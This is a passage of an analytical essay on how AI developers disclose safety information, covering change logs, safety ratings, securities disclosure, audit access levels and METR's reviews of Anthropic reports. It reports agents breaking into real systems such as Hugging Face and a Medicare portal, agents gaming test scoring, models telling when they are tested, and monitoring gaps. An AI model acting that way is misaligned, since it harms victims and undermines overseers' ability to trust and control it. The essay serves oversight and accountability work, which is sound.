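Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first comes from Diane Vaughan's research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. She argued that in an organisation of specialists, nobody sees how all the small departures from the rules add up. The person who writes a change log may likewise know the aims of a revision but not every sentence that colleagues altered to achieve them. This would explain why developers so often mention a general theme without listing the individual changes, but not why they describe weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones.

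The second explanation is that organisations describe their practices to outsiders differently from how they carry them out, so unfavourable changes get less attention. Zhu thinks this explains the difference better but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write change logs may just be enthusiastic about what they have added.

Strengthening a commitment is also more likely to be somebody's project than weakening one. A new review board, for example, takes months to set up, and the people who did the work will want it in the announcement. A weakening may be one of twenty details that disappeared when an editor shortened a chapter. Developers could therefore announce strengthenings more often than weakenings without any wish to look good. Drafts of a change log would help decide between these explanations if they showed whether the writers had a full list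 of changes and which ones they cut.

Whatever the motive, the effect meets the definition of obfuscation if the developer could feasibly have given a clearer account, and it usually could have. A word processor can produce a redline in minutes. Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, perhaps because a redline of a completely rewritten document is hard to read. But that would have been a reason to provide a list of changes instead.

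### Investors overlook changes too

Zhu measured which changes developers mention but did not test whether readers notice them. A diligent reader could find every change by comparing the two versions, but research on company filings suggests that even people with money at stake often don't make that comparison.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared the annual and quarterly reports of American public companies from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier. One of its measures is the share of distinct words that two texts have in common. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, so they score 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only two of eight words with the first sentence, so that pair scores 0.25.

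The researchers then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that changed their reports least and betting against those that changed them most. The return was up to 7% a year higher than standard measures of risk would predict, and over 22% higher when the changes were in the section on risk factors. On average, share prices did not react when the reports came out, but moved over the following months as the news behind the changes emerged.

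In February 2010, for example, the medical company Baxter warned in its annual report that one of its pumps might lead to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The year before, it had mentioned only "additional charges". The new wording did not move the share price. About two months later, newspapers reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in two weeks.

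Two further results suggest that investors hadn't compared the texts. The delayed price movements were smaller when more investors had downloaded both years' reports. Investors also took in changes more easily when the company made the comparison for them, with phrases such as "compared to last year". In nearly every financial table, companies print the previous year's figures beside the current ones, but they rarely do the same for their prose.

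The parallel with safety frameworks is imperfect. Changes to company reports had a negative tone in 86% of cases, partly because shareholders can sue a company that omits bad news. Those companies were adding warnings, while AI developers were mostly loosening promises. The data also end in 2014, and a reader can now ask a language model to compare two documents. Still, investors missed changes they could have profited from noticing, and most readers of a safety framework have nothing comparable to gain.

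### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, and to state whether each change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would go further than California's requirement to justify a modified framework, because a company can give a good reason for a revision without identifying what it changed.

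Anthropic already does something similar for its safety roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of former goals, with the date and reason each was removed. One entry covers a system for finding ways around the model's safeguards, which Anthropic completed in October 2026, ahead of schedule. Early completion is easy to announce, so an abandoned goal would be a better test of the practice. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the framework since the previous report.

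A list of changes is of limited use if the old text is no longer available. Anthropic published a change log covering four versions of the compliance framework it maintains for legal purposes, but Zhu could not find the first three on the site that hosts it. The duty would therefore need to require developers to keep old versions available. Requiring a redline would also help, because readers could use it to find changes missing from the list.

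Listing the material changes in each revision would take a company little time. The eight revisions in the totals had 49 such changes on average. If an employee needed 20 minutes to describe each one, a typical list would take about 16 hours and the longest, with 86 changes, about 29. Without a list, every careful reader has to do much of this work separately, and with less knowledge of what the company intended.

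Other drawbacks are harder to estimate. Lawyers would want to review any list in which a company says it has weakened its commitments, and journalists would quote it. Some developers might delay useful revisions to avoid the legal review and press coverage. Others might call a weakened commitment a "clarification", though a reader with both versions could challenge that description.

Companies could also move their safety promises from their frameworks to other documents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. In November, the company's blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety requirements, including monitoring every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. If OpenAI later stopped this monitoring, a disclosure duty that covered only the framework might not require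 it to tell anyone.

The duty to report changes would be most burdensome for developers that make many specific commitments, since they would have the most revisions to list. A company that promised only to manage risks appropriately would almost never have a change to report.

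## Buyers, investors and the ratings they rely on

Few buyers have time to compare two versions of a safety framework or trace claims through a 200-page system card. An employee choosing an AI model for her company's call centre also has to consider price, speed and data protection. She can question the vendors and test their products, but for the most serious risks she will probably depend on a rating that someone else has based largely on the vendors' own documents.

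### Questions, contracts and tests

A questionnaire lets a buyer ask about what the public documents omit. Exame suggests asking what data the vendor trained the model on, what happens to the information users enter, and how the vendor monitors the model after launch. A law firm that summarises contracts with AI, for example, needs to know how the vendor stores them. The answers will fit the buyer's situation better than a system card does, but they are still only the vendor's own claims. Other customers rarely see them, so a vendor could give different customers different answers without anyone noticing.

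A buyer can also ask for a certificate from an outside body, but the certificate's value depends on what that body examined. A certificate based on the company's procedures for managing risk is not evidence that a particular model resists attack.

A contract can include the kind of warranty that Grossman proposed for claims a buyer can't check. Suppose a vendor claims that its model leaks customer data in no more than 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the buyer expects a million conversations a year. The buyer could ask the vendor to pay $10,000 per leak. If the claim is true, the vendor can expect to pay at most $100,000 a year, but if the real rate is ten times the claimed maximum, it can expect to pay $1 million. A vendor that refuses the term, or charges a lot for it, gives the buyer a reason to doubt the claim. The term is useful only if the buyer can trace a leak to the vendor.

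Her own tests are best at detecting common failures. If a model completes 300 independent trials without a failure, she can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 trials, she would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

### What a rating saves and what it passes on

If 500 buyers each spent ten hours per company reading the safety documents of nine companies, they would spend 45,000 hours in total. A rating organisation might do the same reading in 1,000 hours and publish a table that takes a minute to read. But all 500 buyers would then share its mistakes, including any it took from the documents.

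The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six categories from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies only in the categories within their expertise, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each category, then averaged the six category grades.

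| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | No |
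| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

The letter grades are less informative than the scores. A B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic missed one by 0.04. OpenAI missed a C+ by even less, though the report's text lists its grade as a C+. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade instead of down, Anthropic would have received a B-, and only Mistral would have failed.

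The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little. Yet independent tests do not always confirm what developers report, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model will perform in use.

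The survey can add information that no document contains. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. A company with the same practice could have avoided that advice by not mentioning the practice. Skipping the whole survey would still count against a company, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators.

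### Mistral's objection

The French company Mistral came last in its first appearance in the index. According to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, Mistral responded that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Its models are open, meaning users can download and modify them, while several higher-ranked companies keep theirs closed.

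The objection is reasonable for some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Preventing this is very hard once customers have their own copy of the model. But a low mark on this indicator can still be useful to a buyer, since a model with removable safeguards may be riskier even if its developer is responsible.

Open models also have the advantage that outsiders can run any test they like on them, without the developer's permission and on the exact version they intend to use. The index mostly leaves this out. One indicator includes access to models among the ways a company can support outside researchers, but none measures how easily outsiders can check the company's claims.

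Other low marks have little to do with openness. A company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not its models are open, and Mistral had promised to publish a framework after the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Z.ai, which also makes open models, answered the survey. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

### SaferAI's fixed criteria

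The nonprofit SaferAI rates safety frameworks very differently. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a fixed weight, and a firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
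|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Company practices in general | Safety frameworks only |
| Evidence | Public documents, news, benchmarks and a survey | The text of the framework |
| Weights | Each reviewer decides | Fixed in advance |
| Published reasoning | Evidence and selected comments, but not individual grades | A score, quotations and reasons for each criterion |
| Main weakness | Hard for others to reproduce | Rewards promises whether or not the company keeps them |

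The highest score SaferAI gave was 34%, to Anthropic, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting each other's practices.

The two ratings rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI put Meta narrowly ahead, at 21% to 20%, because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail while Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording. The institute's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind's framework, although they were grading later versions. Agreement between the ratings is not independent confirmation, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

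SaferAI has published more than 100,000 words of reasoning for its scores. Most buyers won't read it, but anyone who disputes a score can find the quotation behind it. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third, so readers can consider the possible conflict of interest.

### Can a company raise its score by publishing more?

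SaferAI once scored all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. It stopped partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could have biased the scores towards larger companies. Its current method avoids this problem, but a company can still earn points for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit even if it then picks an auditor with too little expertise or independence.

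The AI Safety Index is open to the same tactic. If Z.ai published a framework that earned the same grade as Meta's, its mark for safety frameworks would rise by about one point and its overall score by a sixth of that, from 0.88 to about 1.05, lifting it from a D- to a D. Outsiders would gain promises they could hold Z.ai to, but its claims about its existing models would be no easier to check. On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and its first recommendation to all four companies without a framework is to publish one.

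Reviewers who can use their judgement are harder to impress with documents. One panel considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. Because such grades depend on judgement, another panel might have graded the same evidence differently.

Rating organizations could discourage padding by asking every company the same questions and giving points only for answers that outsiders can check. For example, they could ask 20 questions, including what result would have stopped the release and which tests the company ran but did not report.

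| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10 | 20 |
| Answers an outsider can check | 8 | 6 |
| Score for disclosure | 50% | 100% |
| Score for checkable answers | 40% | 30% |

Company B scores twice as high as company A if the rating rewards disclosure, but lower if it rewards answers that outsiders can check. Under the second rating, another hundred pages without methods would not help company B. The rating organisation has to choose the questions, because a company that chose its own could pick only easy ones. At two hours an answer, checking nine companies would take at most 360 hours. For answers too hazardous to publish, the organisation could give credit if an independent auditor had seen the evidence and described what the evidence covered.

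Another solution is to rate how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker, one of which hides malicious instructions in material that a model has to process. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the worst records for exploiting flaws in tests. A single grade for Google would hide this difference, which matters to a buyer choosing between its models.

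Publishing more documents cannot improve these results, though training a model specifically for the benchmarks might. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Outside tests of a model's behaviour cannot show whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

### Investors and securities disclosure

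American public companies must already tell investors about "material" risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this system to AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would explain when an AI failure is material. Companies would report material failures within four business days, as they already do for cyberattacks. They would also explain each year how they use AI, who oversees it and which suppliers they depend on. Machine-readable labels would make the answers easier to compare.

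Strauss and colleagues argue that investors currently learn too little. As evidence, they collected 7,856 company announcements about AI filed with the SEC between November 2022 and September 2025, and used a language model to classify the tone of the 7,440 with enough text. About 67% were positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral, and few dealt with safety. This suggests that companies mostly use these filings to share good news, but announcements on other subjects may be just as positive, and the paper gives no comparable figure for them.

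The proposal would also have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers. Both were private when the paper appeared, and private companies do not have to file these reports. A 2012 US law made it easier to stay private by raising the shareholder threshold for registration from 500 to 2,000. An investment vehicle that pools money from 100 people counts as one shareholder, so 30 of these vehicles could represent 3,000 investors but count as only 30 shareholders. Strauss and colleagues want regulators to count the people behind these vehicles.

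A more basic limitation is that investors care about what a company could lose, which may be much less than the harm it could cause. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it and cost the public $10 trillion. Its shareholders' expected loss is $100 million a year, or 0.01% of the company's value, while the public's is $1 billion. The shareholders might reasonably give little attention to a risk that the public would consider very serious. Securities disclosure is therefore better suited to outages, faulty loan decisions and lawsuits than to catastrophic misuse, though a company that expected to be sued over a disaster would have more to report.

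### Short labels

A standard label would take readers even less time than a rating. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault proposes requiring developers to publish a brief fact sheet with each new base model, the underlying model that others adapt. The sheet could include the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, its scores on standard benchmarks, where the company is headquartered and links to its terms of service. The developer would have to correct the sheet if it learned of a material change or error.

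Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups and so has an interest in keeping their legal duties light. His main objection to fuller reporting is that a large company has a big legal department to handle it, while a start-up may not have a single lawyer. He also argues that many proposed duties would violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Courts are more likely to accept a requirement to disclose commercial information if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is not too burdensome. He thinks predictions about future risks would fail this test.

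Almost everything on the label would be easy to check, but very little of it concerns safety. A buyer would learn when the developer released the model, but not whether anyone had tested it for dangerous capabilities, what result would have caused alarm or which safeguards were on. The label could therefore score very highly for verifiability even though it omits the claims that most need checking.

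Perault's legal argument is also weaker against specific safety results than against general assessments of risk. "With the model, 30 of 150 people finished the exercise" is a factual statement about a past event, whereas "the model poses limited risk" is a judgement. A label could therefore list the safety tests a developer ran, the number of participants, the threshold and the result, with a link to the full report. This would add little work for developers that had already run the tests. The label would also need to list the standard tests the developer had skipped, or developers could avoid bad results by not testing.

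## What audits and incident reports reveal about public statements

Ratings and labels rely heavily on what developers publish about themselves. Outsiders can compare those statements with independent evidence mainly when there is a third-party audit or an incident. In an audit, an outside body examines a developer's claims using access the public lacks. An incident, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, leaves evidence the developer did not choose.

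Audits and incident reports are better evidence of how particular public statements go wrong than of how often they do, because neither gives a fair sample. An auditor usually needs the developer's permission, and a developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse. Incidents become known only if somebody notices them. Suppose company A searches its records thoroughly and finds 8 of the 10 breaches its models have caused, while company B barely looks and finds 2 of 20. If both publish everything they find, company A will seem four times as dangerous, although its models have caused half as many breaches.

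### What each level of access can confirm

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how long an auditor works, what she can see and what she would still miss.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What she could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, using several versions of a model with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
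| 2 | Months, with some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, and careless practice in the areas she samples | Problems in areas she doesn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, and large training runs the company hasn't disclosed | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
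| 4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading inspection | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that she found no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, but she would largely be trusting the company's account of everything else. She could not expect to catch a company that had published only its best results without a second-level audit, so a first-level audit is poor protection against selective detail.

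An audit's findings can also be accurate for the model examined but misleading about the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a company may have a well-protected public product and a riskier internal model, or it may change a filter the week after the audit. They therefore recommend auditing the whole company. If a company refuses access without good justification, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

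### When more data can replace access

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, partly to protect trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used simulations to test whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. A small neural network acted as the auditor, and they varied its size, how many of the model's internal layers it could see, and how many of the model's answers it had.

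The first task was to estimate how differently a simple model treated two groups of people on average. More queries reduced the error substantially, and seeing the model's internals helped very little. This is expected because the average depends only on the model's outputs.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. An auditor who saw only the final answers rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one 50% of the time, no better than guessing, however many answers she collected. Access to the model's internals raised this to roughly 70%, averaged over different amounts of data and computing power.

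The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. But when an auditor with full access and all the data was trained on one kind of lie and tested on others, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

The differences between the tasks are more useful than these figures, which will not carry over to a leading AI system because the simulated auditor was simple and the models in the first two tasks were tiny. An outsider with an ordinary account could check a public model's refusal rate with enough queries, because the rate is an average of outputs. Checking whether the model answering an auditor is the one customers use is closer to the second task, where more queries didn't help. Checking a claim that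 a model has no hidden objective resembles the third, where even full access gave limited protection against an unfamiliar kind of deception.

Giving auditors access also creates risks for the company. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably worry about what a more successful attack on an auditor would expose.

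### How companies describe outside tests and surveys

A system card can name an outside tester without explaining what the tester saw or was free to publish. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR explained in a forum comment that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking, and that OpenAI's system card was clearer about this than METR's own post. He also listed what METR had redacted, including details of a checklist of assurances and some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers needed to find his comment to learn what was missing from METR's post.

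A company can describe the same result quite differently in different documents. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Their answers were Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lets readers compare the published accounts with what Anthropic told METR in private.

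| Where the information appeared | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's February risk report | None of the participants believed the model met the threshold |
| Its system card for Opus 4.6 | Five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and Anthropic followed up with them |
| Its private answers to METR | One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short, and the lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50%" |

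METR concluded that the statement in the risk report was "not accurate". It suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance that the model would soon do a researcher's job below 50%. That wording would have been safe to publish and easy to write, so the original counts as obfuscation because of its effect. Omitting the 50% threshold matters at least as much as omitting the participant who didn't directly answer. All fifteen others could have put the chance at 40%, and the headline result would have been the same.

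The evidence that Anthropic meant to hide this is weak. Anthropic had published the five dissenting answers in its system card, it gave METR the details, and METR expected it to correct the report.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A system card that mentioned only METR's agreement would therefore mislead readers about how well the company had supported its claim.

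### What five redactions concealed

METR could compare the public version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 with the full text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It had done the same for an earlier pilot report (METR, 2025).

Anthropic had redacted five passages, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR found these reasons broadly fair, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

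Some unmarked omissions mattered more. Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from METR changed METR's view of several points. For instance, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying. It also disclosed flaws in an experiment that tested whether the model could secretly carry out a second task, which meant the model was probably less capable of this than the published result suggested.

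Most of these answers made Anthropic's case look stronger, and METR dropped some objections and downgraded others. The experiment's flaws partly helped that case, but they also made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. A company using omissions to hide bad news would be unlikely to leave out so much that helped it, so incomplete writing seems the better explanation. Readers of the public report were still worse off, because nothing in it showed them that information was missing.

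### A private estimate close to two

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

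The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean that the company was confident it was below 2, when it was not. Anthropic could have published the wording it had already written, "close to 2, and possibly above", without giving competitors any hint about how to speed up their own research.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

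METR separately studied, in much more depth, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It examined internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that a system card six weeks earlier had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The card gave readers that minimum but no indication that the true figure might be twice as high.

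The public can check little of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

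Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would give others "a roadmap" and make the danger worse. This is a good reason to withhold methods, but withholding them also suits a company that wants to stay ahead. Outsiders can't tell from the published text how much each motive contributed.

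### Who decides what an auditor can publish

The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal, even within a single year.

| Work in 2026 | What the outsiders could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March) | The unredacted report and answers to questions | Redact the review or veto it |
| Review of the February risk report's section on automated research (May) | Non-public supporting material, including the survey questions | Redact the review or veto it |
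| Joint assessment of four companies (February to March) | Non-public information from each company | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave without announcement |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face breach (August) | Six days at OpenAI's offices for three researchers, with seven agreed questions | Redact non-public information |
| Review of the August risk report's section on misalignment (October) | The internal report only | Redact the review or veto it |
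| Study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic (November) | About 11 weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

Anthropic could have vetoed three of METR's reviews but let METR publish them all. METR rephrased one minor point in the March review to protect confidential information. Anthropic redacted nothing from the other two, even though in the May review METR called one of Anthropic's claims inaccurate and its evidence inadequate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review.

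These points count against a general charge of obfuscation, because a company trying to keep outsiders from checking its claims could easily have stopped them. The evidence is stronger for the first two reviews because Anthropic let METR tell the public that they were under way, so vetoing either one would have raised questions.

The joint assessment had no such protection. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that any company could have left partway through for any reason without public notice. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It considered these terms better than earlier ones that had required companies to approve some evaluation reports, but it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". The problems METR reported are therefore stronger evidence than the absence of others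 from its report.

METR accepts donations, but it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. Not taking their money gives it some protection from their influence, but it can't do this work unless they keep inviting it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their cyberattack skills. Other breaches came to light over the next two months.

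| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| Claude models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
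| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breached a fourth organisation | January | August | 9 September, by Anthropic |
| An incident occurred during a test at Google | May | By September | A press report, which Google confirmed in September |

Hugging Face, the victim in the first of these incidents, announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had chosen a target with weaker monitoring, the public might have learned of the attack much later.

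The time between an incident and its disclosure includes the time a company takes to discover the incident and the time it then takes to tell the public. Slow discovery suggests that the company was not watching closely enough. If it delays after discovery, it knows and is keeping quiet, perhaps for a good reason such as giving the victim time to fix a weakness. Most of the delay in disclosing the fourth Anthropic breach came before discovery. The company took at least six months to learn of the breach, then less than six weeks to tell the public.

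The Medicare case is different because the 84 days between the access and the notification could reflect slow detection or slow reporting. If OpenAI noticed the access on 19 June, it waited almost 12 weeks to tell the government, and the remedy would be a reporting deadline. If it noticed on 9 September, it told the government the next day, and the remedy would be better monitoring. An incident report should therefore give the date of discovery as well as the dates of the event and the announcement, and ideally the date the company told the victim.

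A company can't disclose what it hasn't found, so judging companies only by how quickly they report would reward those that don't look for problems. California's reporting duty does not fill this gap. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger it.

### The companies' explanations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company at first reported only three breaches. The company had about 141,000 test transcripts to review and wanted to disclose its findings quickly, so it used an AI agent to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material to send to METR.

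Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search was far more thorough, although it relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise misconduct by others. The July announcement was incomplete because Anthropic didn't know about the fourth breach, and nothing in this account suggests that it was concealing a breach.

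All four breaches happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released versions have.

Anthropic went further in its explanation to Congress. According to a critic's list quoted by Mowshowitz, the company said in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back. A configuration error can explain why the models could reach real computers, but not what they were trying to do or whether they should have noticed that the targets were real. Anthropic could have told Congress that it knew how the models had reached those computers and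 was still studying their behaviour.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in its test isolated, but METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. The investigators could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. The investigation therefore provides stronger evidence of what the agents did in July than of what the same model might do again.

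### What earlier safety statements were worth

The January breach also affects how to read the reassurances that followed. In its February report on sabotage, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6's limited abilities and the company's security and monitoring made it very difficult for the model to take ambitious harmful actions. METR agreed in March that the risk was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents".

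An early version of that model had already broken into a real organisation's systems, and neither Anthropic nor METR knew. This doesn't refute either statement, because Anthropic was writing about catastrophic harm, METR was referring to public use, and the breach took place in a test without the usual protections. But if a breach can go undiscovered for months, the absence of known incidents after a few weeks is weak evidence that none occurred.

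METR had already seen a related weakness in Anthropic's monitoring, which then covered only about 10% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool. METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. It also warned that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might miss problems, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. In this case, the audit was a better guide to what could go wrong than Anthropic's overall rating, even though METR agreed with the rating.

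The breaches also show why the choice of what to audit matters. Even a careful audit of the released version of Claude, with all its safeguards on, would not have revealed a faulty connection in a test environment. Anthropic's August risk report has separate sections on isolating and monitoring models during tests, which give auditors specific claims to check.

### Candid reports

In August, Anthropic disclosed a failure that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that conversations by the company's contractors ran without its filters for dangerous biology from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review what people had typed in that period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate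 attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. A company intent on looking safe would be unlikely to volunteer this. The disclosure is specific enough for a reader to object that an AI model did the first round of checking, or to ask why the report came four months after the gap ended.

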